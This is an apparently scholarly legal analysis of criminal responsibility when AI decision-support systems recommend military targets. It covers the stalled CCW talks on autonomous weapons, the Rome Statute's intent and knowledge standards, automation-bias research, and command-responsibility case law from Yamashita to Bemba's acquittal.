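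Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened on the last night. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates considered a text that would have had the experts "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a non-committal process that leaves Russia and the United States with a veto.

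The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Even a binding protocol might do little about AI that only recommends targets. The December draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Scharf and Bazzy criticise UN experts for concentrating on such weapons while armies already use decision-support systems.

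| Proposal | Whom it reaches | What it needs | Chief cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime of reckless or negligent deployment | Commanders and officials who put a system into use | New national laws, or an amendment to the Rome Statute | Courts must decide how much risk was acceptable, with little data on human error |
| Strict liability for ultrahazardous AI attacks (Carpenter; Swart) | Those responsible for the attack, however careful they were | New national laws, or an amendment to the Rome Statute | Blameless people may go to prison, and armies may give up software that reduces errors |
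| Article 8 tris (Tsilonis) | People who commit ICC crimes using autonomous weapons | A vote by ICC members, then acceptance by each state | Years of delay, and no coverage of decision-support systems |
| Criminal liability of machines (Hallevy) | The software | National laws that allow a machine to stand trial | Attention moves away from the people who built and used it |
| War torts (Crootof) | States | A treaty and a body to hear claims | Nobody is condemned, and rich states can afford to pay |
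| Treating future fully autonomous weapons like state organs (Pacholska) | States | Acceptance by courts and governments | Victims have few places to sue, and the law on honest mistakes remains unsettled |
| Administrative accountability (Dickinson) | Members of the armed forces, including the merely careless | Armies willing to investigate and discipline their own members | The army judges itself, often in secret |
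| CCW instrument on autonomous weapons | States, and their forces through national rules | Consensus among 128 parties | Any one state can block or weaken it |

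## Whether relying on a machine's recommendation can amount to criminal intent

The case for widening criminal liability is weaker if courts can already treat reliance on a doubtful recommendation as a form of intent. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes a responsibility gap in which no human has the state of mind the crime requires when an algorithm or "a human relying on an algorithm" carries out an attack. That description rules out treating such reliance as intent. Defenders of existing law answer that an officer who knew enough about the software's faults can be guilty. How much the officer must have known depends on the wording of Article 30 of the Rome Statute and on whether the court applies it.

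### The text of Article 30

Article 30 covers every crime in the Statute "unless otherwise provided". It allows a conviction "only if the material elements are committed with intent and knowledge". The material elements, each with its own mental test, are the accused's conduct, the circumstances that make it criminal and, for some crimes, a consequence.

| Element | Required state of mind | In the shelter strike |
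|---|---|---|
| Conduct | The person "means to engage in the conduct" | The commander means to authorise the attack |
| Consequence | The person wants to bring the result about, or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events" | If the charge requires deaths, she wants them or knows that they will follow |
| Circumstance | "Awareness that a circumstance exists" | She knows that the people in the building are civilians |

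The words "will occur in the ordinary course of events" cover people who foresee a result without wanting it. A man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo may hope that the passengers survive, but he knows they won't. Lawyers call this oblique intention, and Article 30 treats it as intent.

For the crime of attacking civilians, the Elements of Crimes also require that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack. In 2008 the judges who confirmed the charges against Katanga said that the crime covers "first and foremost" direct intent, according to extracts collected by the Case Matrix Network, which runs a database of international criminal law. That wording leaves some room for oblique intention, but not obviously for anything less.

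### How the ICC came to require near-certainty

The ICC started with a looser reading. In the recorded lecture *ICC Statute Article 30(2)(b)*, Porro (2017) explains that the judges who confirmed the charges against Thomas Lubanga in 2007 accepted dolus eventualis. If the risk of a crime was substantial, they would infer from the accused's decision to go ahead that he had accepted it. If the risk was low, they required clear or express acceptance. Under that approach, the main question in a trial over software with a 10 percent error rate would have been whether one in ten is a substantial risk.

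The court changed direction in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician accused over killings, rapes and looting by his militia in the Central African Republic. The ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) held that Article 30 excludes dolus eventualis, recklessness and anything lower. The judges relied mainly on the word "will". They reasoned that drafters who wanted to cover a mere risk could have written "may occur". They read "will occur" as requiring "virtual certainty", meaning that the result follows unless something unforeseen prevents it.

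The judges found support for their reading of Article 30 in the drafting history. An early draft of the Statute contained a paragraph defining recklessness, which would have applied only where a particular crime expressly allowed it. Negotiators deleted that paragraph at the 1998 conference in Rome. The judges also invoked the rule that courts must construe crimes strictly, and said they would not broaden Article 30 merely to make more people liable. They declined to send Bemba to trial as a co-perpetrator because the evidence did not show the required state of mind.

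Later judgments followed this reading. In 2014, the trial judges in Katanga's case described the standard as "near but not absolute certainty", in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network. In Lubanga's appeal, the ICC (2014) confirmed the standard and criticised Lubanga's trial judges for describing it in terms of "risk", a term used for recklessness.

This test is very hard to meet for a single strike. A commander who knows that one flag in ten is wrong is nowhere near certain that a particular flagged building is a shelter. Even a commander who thinks the building is slightly more likely to be a shelter than a barracks might not meet the test. It remains unclear how sure the accused must be that the people attacked are civilians. Their civilian status is a circumstance, and Article 30 applies the phrase "will occur" only to consequences. The accused must be aware that the circumstance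 exists, but the Statute does not specify a degree of certainty.

ICC judges have been more flexible about the evidence for intent than about its definition. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that the trial judgments against Katanga and another Congolese militia leader, Bosco Ntaganda, treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent to attack civilians. The accused must still at least have known that civilians were in the area. This inference would help prosecutors against someone who shells a whole district, but much less against an officer who approves strikes on one building at a time and believes each building to be military.

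### The Yugoslavia tribunal's lower standard

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo, and the ICTY convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against its civilians. The judges relied on the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I to define "wilfully" in the Protocol. The definition includes a person who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". It excludes ordinary negligence, where someone acts without thinking about the consequences. The appeals judges endorsed this definition in 2006 and took the same approach in 2008 in the case of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general convicted over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik.

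In *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(i)* (2017), Arne Willy Dahl, a former head of Norway's military legal service, describes an attacker who assumes that the target is lawful but does not care whether it is. This is enough for guilt under Galić. An attacker who believes the target is lawful but has not done everything feasible to check is not necessarily guilty, although skipping the checks can be a sign of recklessness.

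On the reported facts, the commanders who approved Lavender's list would be much more exposed to criminal liability under this standard than at the ICC. They reportedly knew that about one name in ten was wrong, so they were aware that following the list could mean attacking civilians. They could argue that they didn't accept that outcome because they relied on intelligence officers to catch the errors. That argument would be weak if they also knew that the officers spent 20 seconds on a name and mainly confirmed that it belonged to a man.

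However, Galić is an imperfect precedent for such a case. The judges found that his forces had deliberately targeted civilians, so they hardly needed the lower standard to convict him. It is less certain how that standard would apply to officers who wanted to hit fighters but took too little care.

The gap between the two standards also affects how to read the United Nations mission's finding that the Minab strike was an indiscriminate attack involving more than "mere negligence". That wording is close to recklessness, which would not satisfy Article 30. *Towards a Better Understanding of the Concept of 'Indiscriminate Attack'* (2021) finds the concept too imprecise to decide individual guilt, because it covers attackers with very different states of mind, from a wish to kill civilians to callous disregard for their lives. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so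 an ICC prosecutor would have to show that such an attack amounted to an intentional attack on civilians.

### Marta Bo's two conclusions

Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examines whether the ICC could adopt something like the Galić standard for attacks on civilians, both when software supports a human decision and when the weapons are partly autonomous. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), the problem is that the person using the AI takes a risk that civilians will be hit, while the relevant war crimes require intent. Bo argues that reading the crime of attacking civilians to include dolus eventualis and recklessness would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts that risk.

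The best textual argument for such a reading is that Article 30 is only a default. Article 8 punishes "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians, and if that word has its own, broader meaning, the Statute has "otherwise provided". But "intentionally" is an odd word for a standard lower than intent. The Elements of Crimes also require that the accused "intended" civilians to be the object of the attack, and the judges in Bemba's case insisted on strict construction. Bo's proposal is more convincing as an account of what the law should punish than as a prediction of what the ICC will do.

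She also argues that a lower standard would not close the gap in most situations where people and machines work together, because even dolus eventualis would not be met. That standard requires a person to have seen a risk and accepted it. Working with AI changes what people notice and how they judge it, and an officer looking at a confident recommendation may see no risk at all.

### When the target is military but too many civilians die

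Software can correctly identify a command post but fail to detect the families on the floors below. The charge would then be launching a disproportionate attack, which requires that the accused knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

Under the ICC's general rule, the accused need not personally have made the value judgments in a crime's definition. Footnote 37 of the Elements of Crimes makes an exception for the judgment that harm is "excessive". The accused must have weighed the harm against the military advantage and judged it excessive. Coco concludes that someone who overtrusted a machine will probably not have made that judgment. The footnote therefore makes it harder to convict a commander who never thought about proportionality than one who judged the harm excessive and attacked anyway.

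The ICTY's approach was less favorable to such a commander. In Galić, the trial judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. The accused had to know the circumstances that created this expectation, but could not escape liability by failing to draw the obvious conclusion.

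With AI tools, commanders may more often skip the proportionality judgment. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that these tools can reduce it to arithmetic. Militaries already use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a preset number of expected civilian deaths that helps determine how a strike is handled. If the estimate is 14 deaths and the limit is 15, a commander may approve the strike without asking whether the target is worth 14 lives. The person who set the limit may then have made the most deliberate judgment about civilian deaths. An investigator could ask why that person thought 15 deaths acceptable for a junior militant, but would still need to connect the answer to what that person knew about a specific attack.

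### One wrong target in ten

A known error rate seems to offer a way around the certainty requirement. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the errors are independent, and nobody catches them before the strike, the chance that a series of n strikes includes at least one wrong target is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Strikes | Chance of at least one wrong target | Average number of wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
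| 10 | 65% | 1 |
| 22 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 44 | 99% | 4.4 |

A commander who understands these figures can be almost certain that 44 strikes will include at least one on a wrong target. At the pace one Lavender officer described, a single analyst could pass that number within a day or two.

A prosecutor could find some support in the Lubanga appeal, where the ICC did not require proof that Lubanga was certain, when he agreed to the common plan, that any particular child would join. By the same reasoning, a commander could intend the wrongful strikes that a target list makes inevitable without knowing which strikes those will be. Ordinary morality supports this up to a point. A baker who knows that one loaf in ten contains broken glass and sells the whole batch can't excuse himself by saying that each customer would probably be fine.

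The analogy fails on the intent that the crime requires. Lubanga's co-perpetrators had already been recruiting and training children when they made their plan, and the judges found that they knew this was continuing. A commander who uses the list might not know of any particular civilian on it, and she would remove the wrong targets if she could identify them. Saying that she "intended" civilians to be the object of attack number 31 because one of the 44 was bound to be wrong changes the meaning of the word.

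If a court treated the virtual certainty of hitting some civilians by mistake as intent, it would also make every senior commander in a long war guilty of attacking civilians, however careful she was. Even if the software were wrong only once in a hundred times, the chance of at least one wrong target would reach 99 percent after 459 strikes. Artillery crews and other soldiers working without AI make mistakes too, so any army that fights for long enough can be virtually certain of hitting civilians by mistake. A careless commander differs from a careful one because she could reasonably have reduced the errors. That makes the risk unjustified, which is a question of recklessness rather than certainty.

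Near-certainty across a campaign therefore does not by itself prove intent in any single attack, but it establishes that the people who approved the system knew what it would do over time. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient could give that knowledge great weight.

Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. If software mistakes one kind of building for another because of a fault in its training data, it will repeat the mistake with other buildings of that kind. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every recommendation in a batch is wrong and a 90 percent chance that none is, so the chance of at least one wrong target stays at 10 percent however many strikes follow. But once an assessment after the first strikes reveals the fault, the commander knows that the next similar recommendation is probably wrong too. A court would then be much closer to finding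 that the commander knew a particular attack would hit the wrong target than if the commander had known only an average error rate.

Using a very inaccurate weapon can itself be evidence of intent. In the ICTY's trial of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, the judges inferred that his side had wanted to affect Muslim civilians because it had fired home-made mortars, which were hard to aim, into the old quarter of Vitez, according to the Case Matrix Network. However, the appeals judges overturned most of Blaškić's convictions in 2004, and software that is right nine times in ten is far more accurate than those mortars. No one has established how inaccurate software would have to be for the comparison to be fair. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 percent would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds wide disagreement about how much error is tolerable.

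### When there is doubt about a particular person

Under humanitarian law, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one (Additional Protocol I, Article 50). Article 52 similarly requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that places such as schools and houses are not in military use.

It is disputable whether a one-in-ten chance of error amounts to doubt. If any doubt were enough, armies could hardly ever attack fighters who don't wear uniforms. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. But the error rate is an average. A man the software marked because he uses a militant's old phone is a much more doubtful target than one analysts have heard giving orders. An officer who looks only at the score can't tell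 them apart, so he can't know whether he ought to be in doubt. Approving recommendations wholesale is therefore very hard to defend under humanitarian law.

The appeals judges in Blaškić explained that the presumption of civilian status is a rule for how soldiers should behave, and that in a criminal trial the prosecution still has to prove that the victim was a civilian. In Galić, the trial judges said that in doubtful cases the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim to be a combatant.

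The ICTY sometimes required even less than recklessness about the victim's status. In a case about killings by Macedonian police in 2001, the appeals judges relied on findings that the gunmen "were aware or should have been aware" that the victims were not fighting, as passages collected by the Case Matrix Network show. One victim, Rami Jusufi, was unarmed and in civilian clothes when police shot him at close range at his front door. It would be harder to say what an analyst "should have been aware" of when the evidence in front of him was a name and a number, because a court would have to decide which other records he should have opened.

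### Honest mistakes and the Rendulic rule

Coco stresses that a mistake of fact doesn't have to be reasonable to excuse someone under Article 32. If the analyst honestly believed that the building was a barracks because the software classified it as one, he lacked the knowledge that Article 30 requires, however foolish that belief was.

A mistaken belief can negate intent only if it is genuine, and judges may conclude from its absurdity that the accused is lying. The mistake must also concern something that matters to the crime. An officer who means to kill one civilian but kills another because of a software error has still intentionally attacked a civilian.

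Courts judge commanders' decisions by the information they had at the time. Military lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after the German general Lothar Rendulic. While retreating from Finland into northern Norway in late 1944, he ordered the destruction of homes and other buildings across Finnmark because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. The pursuit did not come. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge because he could "honestly conclude" from the situation as it appeared to him that military necessity required the destruction. It convicted him of other crimes.

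The rule protects a commander from being judged in hindsight, and the number of deaths at a shelter does not show what she knew when she approved the strike. She may still be responsible for information she failed to look at. Dahl would have a court consider information that was, or could reasonably have been, available to the accused at the time of the attack. That wording suits recklessness or negligence better than Article 30, which depends on what the accused actually knew.

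At Minab, an analyst's note about changes at the site was reportedly stored in a system that did not share information with the one used to plan the strike. If that is correct, the staff who prepared the strike may have had no practical access to the note. But the UN mission found that the school was clearly identifiable, which suggests that they could have compared the building with recent images.

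A commander's information includes an AI system's recommendation and anything she knows about how far to trust it. In his 2026 article on modes of liability, Coco sets out two views of how much users ought to know. One is that they need an advanced understanding of how the system works, while the other is that this would be an unreasonable burden and a court should ask what they knew about the system's likely effects in the place where they used it. The second view is more practical, because a commander can grasp that a system performs badly in cities without understanding its neural network.

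### Automation bias in experiments

On 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but they trusted it and fired, killing both airmen aboard. Coco uses this incident to ask what would have followed if the aircraft had been civilian.

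Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1990s, mostly in aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges to monitor, and some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, and the computer was nearly always right. Students with the computer noticed only 59 percent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same problems. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

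Mosier and colleagues (1998) showed 25 airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all shut down the healthy engine, although no other instrument indicated a fire. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. An honest officer might therefore testify that other intelligence had confirmed a target when it had not, so a court would do better to rely on records of what the screen showed.

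Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested a task closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Giving army officers a short introduction to a new tool might therefore make them more likely to trust it too much.

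The experiments tested students, airline pilots and members of the public rather than targeting officers, and no lives were at stake. Coco gives reasons to expect more overtrust in war, including combat stress and a reluctance in strict hierarchies to contradict an expensive system. He also notes that people trust a machine more when it has long been reliable, when they have little left to do themselves, and when they have too many other tasks. An officer who relied on a good system may therefore be the least likely to have noticed the risk when it failed.

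### When overtrust excuses and when it is culpable

The experiments help the defence by making it believable that a trained officer sincerely accepted a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. They don't prove that a particular officer did so, because he may have understood the contrary evidence and not cared.

Coco considers a drone that reports a civilian car as a military vehicle. In one version the operator approves its request to fire, and in another it will fire unless he intervenes, and he doesn't. Under the Rome Statute, his overtrust in the drone would probably excuse him in both versions, because he did not know that the people in the car were civilians. Under the ICTY's recklessness standard, it would excuse him only if he saw no risk that they were. Overtrust can itself be the fault only under a negligence standard, where the court asks whether a reasonable operator would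 have trusted the machine as much. Some national laws might punish such negligence, but the ICC could not convict him of attacking civilians on that basis.

Automation bias can be conscious or unconscious, and the difference matters under the recklessness standard. An operator who thinks "this looks like a family car, but the computer is usually right" has noticed a danger and gone ahead, whereas one who never registers the conflicting image has not accepted any risk. The Lavender officer who called the human contribution a stamp of approval seems to have understood how little the review added, at least by the time he spoke to a reporter. If he understood this during the reviews, his overtrust was at least partly deliberate.

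Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a negligence offence, with lower sentences, partly because the threat of being held to account may make people check more carefully. The evidence for this effect is mixed. Some early experiments found that participants who had to justify their decisions made fewer errors. But in the 1998 study, telling the airline pilots they were accountable made no clear difference, though pilots who already felt responsible checked more often and made fewer mistakes.

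Training officers to distrust their systems has its own dangers. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to an account Coco cites, one cause was the crew's failure to trust a correct computer assessment. A rule that punished every officer who followed a wrong recommendation, but none who wrongly rejected a good one, would encourage that mistake.

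### Choosing not to know

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat a person as knowing a fact if he realised that it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it so that he could later deny knowledge. The doctrine would cover the shelter analyst if the army's register had shown a probable match for the building and he had closed the window without reading it, telling a colleague that he would rather not see it.

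The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed reading "knowledge" in Article 30 to include wilful blindness. Coco reports that no ICC judgment has done so. He adds that wilful blindness might not be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, because a person deemed to know that civilians are present may still not intend them to be the object of the attack. This objection is weaker if the accused believed that the building contained only civilians, since there would then be nothing else in it for him to attack.

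Wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to avoid confirming it in order to deny knowledge later. A known error rate of one in ten does not make it highly probable that a given target is civilian, so an officer who skips the check may be reckless but is not wilfully blind. The American commanders who reportedly ignored prompts to re-verify old intelligence on Iran were in a hurry, which is a different motive. To prove wilful blindness over Minab, a prosecutor would need evidence that someone suspected the building was a school and avoided finding out for that reason, such as a message telling staff not to open its file.

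## What courts have required before convicting a commander

Article 30's strict test applies "unless otherwise provided", and Article 28 sets a different test for people in charge of others. A military commander can be guilty of murders that she neither wanted nor knew about if she should have known that her forces were committing them and did too little to stop them. This standard of fault is lower, but the prosecution must also prove that she had control over the killers and failed to use it, which it would not have to prove against the killers themselves. Courts have argued since 1945 about how much control, knowledge and neglect is enough.

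### Yamashita and the missing proof of knowledge

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's 14th Army Group in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, shortly before American forces landed. Until Japan's surrender the following September, Japanese forces there murdered, tortured and raped very large numbers of civilians and prisoners, mostly on Luzon. An American military commission tried Yamashita in Manila in late 1945.

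Yamashita insisted he had known nothing of the crimes, and the commission did not find that he had ordered or known of any particular one. It found that the atrocities were widespread, that Japanese officers had methodically supervised many of them, and that Yamashita had "failed to provide effective control" of his troops, and it sentenced him to hang. The commission said it would be absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, but that he could be criminally liable if such crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and control them.

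The US Supreme Court refused to intervene in Yamashita's case in February 1946, by a vote of six to two, as Time reported. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote for the majority that the law of war obliges a commander to take appropriate measures within his power to control his troops. In a dissent reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948), Justice Wiley Rutledge said he could not tell from the findings whether Yamashita had knowingly let the crimes happen or had merely failed to discover them. "In capital cases such ambiguity is wholly out of place," he wrote. The defence said, and the government did not dispute, that the only proof of knowledge came from written statements by people the defence could not cross-examine. The defence lawyers had three weeks to prepare for 64 allegations, and received 59 more three days before the hearings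 began.

Yamashita's case established that failing to control troops can itself make a commander a war criminal, but it left open what the commander must have known. The War Crimes Commission thought that crimes on such a scale showed either that Yamashita knew of them or that he had failed in a duty to find out. It concluded that the law on this point awaited "further elucidation and consolidation". ICTY judges later read the case to mean that the scale and duration of the atrocities must have put Yamashita on notice. That inference is sensible, but the Manila commission never expressly made it, so it does not fully answer Rutledge's dissent.

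Other postwar trials had better evidence. The American tribunal that acquitted Lothar Rendulic over the destruction in Finnmark convicted his co-defendant, Field Marshal Wilhelm List. List had received reports that German troops were killing thousands of people in reprisals and never called anyone to account.

Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, holds superiors responsible if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach. The negotiators rejected a broader "should have known" test.

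### Čelebići and the three elements

In 1992 Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces held prisoners in a camp at Čelebići, where guards tortured and killed some of them. The ICTY tried four men over these crimes. It convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, mainly as the guards' superior, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated forces in the surrounding area.

The case produced the three elements that courts still use:

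1. The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime and had effective control over them.
2. The accused knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit the crime or had done so.
3. The accused did not do what was necessary and reasonable to stop the crime or to punish the people who committed it.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. Mucić disputed that authority without a formal post was enough. On appeal, the ICTY (2001) answered that many modern wars are fought by improvised armies, and that a court would be powerless if it required a letter of appointment for every commander. Formal rank still helps the prosecution, because judges may presume that an appointed commander has control unless the evidence shows otherwise.

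Influence over the perpetrators is not enough to convict someone as their superior. The prosecution stressed that Delalić had issued orders about running the camp and had acted for the supreme command in Sarajevo. It argued that anyone with "substantial influence" over the perpetrators should count as their superior. The judges disagreed and upheld his acquittal (ICTY, *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case*, 2001).

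The appeal judges also held that a superior had "reason to know" only if information was available that would have put him on notice. Prosecutors wanted the term to cover a superior who lacked information because he had seriously neglected his duty to obtain it, but the judges found that customary law imposed no general duty to know. A commander who sets up no system for monitoring his troops may deserve military discipline, but that failure alone doesn't make him guilty of their crimes.

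The information can be quite general, however. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. He need not have read a report containing such information, as long as it was available to him. If he had the means to find out and deliberately did not, the court may presume that he knew.

A court can infer actual knowledge from the circumstances, even if the commander received no specific warnings. The Case Matrix Network reproduces the ICTY's list of relevant facts, which includes the number and type of crimes, how long they continued, the speed of operations and where the commander was at the time. A year of massacres around a headquarters is strong evidence that the commander knew, unlike a single killing by a distant patrol.

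Under the Čelebići rule, a commander who receives reports and leaves them unopened is in more legal danger than one who arranges never to receive any, unless the prosecution can prove that the second acted deliberately.

### Blaškić and the place of negligence

Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia during attacks on Muslim villages. His trial judges held that ignorance is no defence if it results from a commander's negligence in his duties. They sentenced him to 45 years in prison, mainly for ordering crimes but also for his failures as a commander (ICTY, 2004).

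Blaškić's lawyers argued on appeal that the trial judges had in effect invented a crime of "negligent murder". The prosecution conceded that the judges had misstated the law but said the error had not affected the result. The ICTY appeals judges restored the Čelebići test and endorsed the Rwanda tribunal's warning that talk of negligence in this area is likely to cause "confusion of thought".

Carelessness still matters. Under Čelebići, a commander who through mere carelessness never opens a report on his desk still had reason to know what was in it. But his carelessness can make him guilty only if there was a report or some other warning, as Blaškić requires.

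The appeals judges also rejected Blaškić's argument that failing to punish matters only if it leads to further crimes. They cited the Tokyo tribunal's judgment against Japan's wartime prime minister, Hideki Tojo. The tribunal faulted him because nobody had been punished for the Bataan Death March, in which many American and Filipino prisoners had already died. A commander who could have prevented a crime also cannot make up for failing to do so by punishing the soldiers later, according to a ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network.

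What a commander must do depends on his powers. If he cannot put soldiers on trial, he may sometimes meet his duty by reporting them to an authority that can.

### The knowledge tests in Article 28

The Rome Statute has separate tests for military and civilian superiors. Under Article 28(a), military commanders and people "effectively acting" as such are liable if they knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". Under Article 28(b), other superiors must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and the crimes must have concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control.

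The ICC judges who sent Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial in 2009 read the ICC's test for military commanders as stricter than the ICTY's. In their view, "should have known" obliges a commander to seek information about what her troops are doing, even if none has reached her, so negligently failing to find out can be enough to meet the test. The ICTY had suggested in Čelebići that the difference might be small, since even general information can oblige a commander to inquire further. The two tests differ most when she has no information. The invented cases below show the likely results.

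| What the superior did | ICTY | ICC, military commander | ICC, civilian superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a report of killings and did nothing | Knew | Knew | Knew |
| Left a clear report of killings unopened | Had reason to know | Should have known | Liable only if she consciously disregarded it |
| Heard that a violent unit was drinking before a raid and asked no questions | Had reason to know | Should have known | Probably not liable, because the information did not clearly indicate crimes |
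| Set up no reporting system and heard nothing | Not liable, unless she was deliberately avoiding knowledge | Liable if a careful commander would have found out | Not liable |

One reason for treating civilians more leniently is that a minister or company director rarely has a general's powers of discipline. Customary law has no clear equivalent of the ICC's civilian test. The Čelebići trial judges, in a passage quoted by the Case Matrix Network, required civilian superiors to have a degree of control similar to that of military commanders. The appeal judges left open whether both should face the same test.

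The Rwanda tribunal applied the "reason to know" standard to a civilian, Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the radio station RTLM, which urged its listeners to attack Tutsi. The appeals judges found that he at least had reason to know of a significant risk of incitement by the station's journalists, according to an extract in *Had reason to know standard*, a page in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the tribunals' successor body. It did not matter that nobody had officially described the broadcasts as criminal.

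### Commanders who arrive after the crime

Amir Kubura became acting commander of a Bosnian Army brigade on 1 April 1993. ICTY prosecutors charged him and General Enver Hadžihasanović over crimes that included killings by the brigade's soldiers at Dusina on 26 January, more than two months before Kubura took over. He could not have prevented the killings, but the prosecution argued that he should have punished the killers once he was in charge.

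By three votes to two, the appeals judges threw out the charges against Kubura for crimes committed before he became commander. The ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003) says that they found no state practice supporting such liability and that any doubt had to benefit the accused. They also read Article 28, which refers to forces that "were committing or about to commit" crimes, as excluding crimes from before a commander's time. The judges agreed unanimously that command responsibility applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

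The majority was right to be cautious about creating a crime after the event, but its rule leaves an obvious gap. If an army replaces a commander the day after a massacre, he may no longer have the power to punish the killers, and his successor commits no crime under this doctrine by failing to punish them. The successor might still be guilty if they kill again under his command, because his knowledge of the first massacre would put him on notice.

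### Bemba's conviction

Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), a Congolese rebel movement with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, fight off a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and looted. On 21 March 2016 the ICC convicted Bemba as a person effectively acting as a military commander. It later sentenced him to 18 years in prison, according to its *Non-authoritative summary of appeal judgment* (2018).

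Bemba had taken some action. The trial judges listed eight steps, including an inquiry, two later fact-finding missions, a speech to the troops, a court martial, and letters to a United Nations representative and a human rights organisation. They considered them all inadequate. The inquiry had not pursued reports of rape. Only seven soldiers stood trial, all for looting minor items and small sums of money. One mission looked only into looting, and during the other, armed MLC soldiers moved among the people being interviewed.

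The judges also thought that Bemba mainly wanted to protect his movement's image. They listed measures he could have taken, such as training and supervising the troops properly, giving clearer orders, dismissing officers who had committed or condoned crimes, and keeping soldiers away from civilians. Above all, he could have withdrawn his forces, which he considered in November 2002 but did not do until March 2003.

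### The acquittal

On 8 June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. They first ruled that many of the crimes he was convicted of fell outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of looting (ICC, 2018). They then held that the trial judges had made serious errors in finding that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

The best-known of the errors the majority found was that the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it was for Bemba, as "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country", to investigate crimes and prosecute soldiers. The majority also held that they had misjudged the importance of his motives. In paragraphs reproduced in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), it added that a court cannot fault a commander's measures merely because of shortfalls in how they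 were carried out. If he sets up an independent inquiry, he must not interfere with it.

Bemba had also complained more broadly that the trial judges relied on hindsight, comparing his conduct with a list of hypothetical measures without giving him a chance to show which were impossible. For example, his troops were fighting as part of a larger force, and he said that moving them on his own initiative could have exposed them to friendly fire. The prosecution replied that he had enough notice of the measures, and that errors about some of them would not undermine the conviction.

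In their dissent (ICC, 2018), Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański said they would have upheld the conviction. One of the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the majority set the bar "quite low", although the words "all" and "necessary" in Article 28 suggest high expectations. Outside critics concentrated on the remark about remoteness. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that distinctions based on location could help distant commanders avoid their duties, and adds that the trial judges had taken Bemba's location into account. The organisation's *Making sense of command responsibility* defends the use of evidence about motive, which can help a court judge whether a measure was reasonable.

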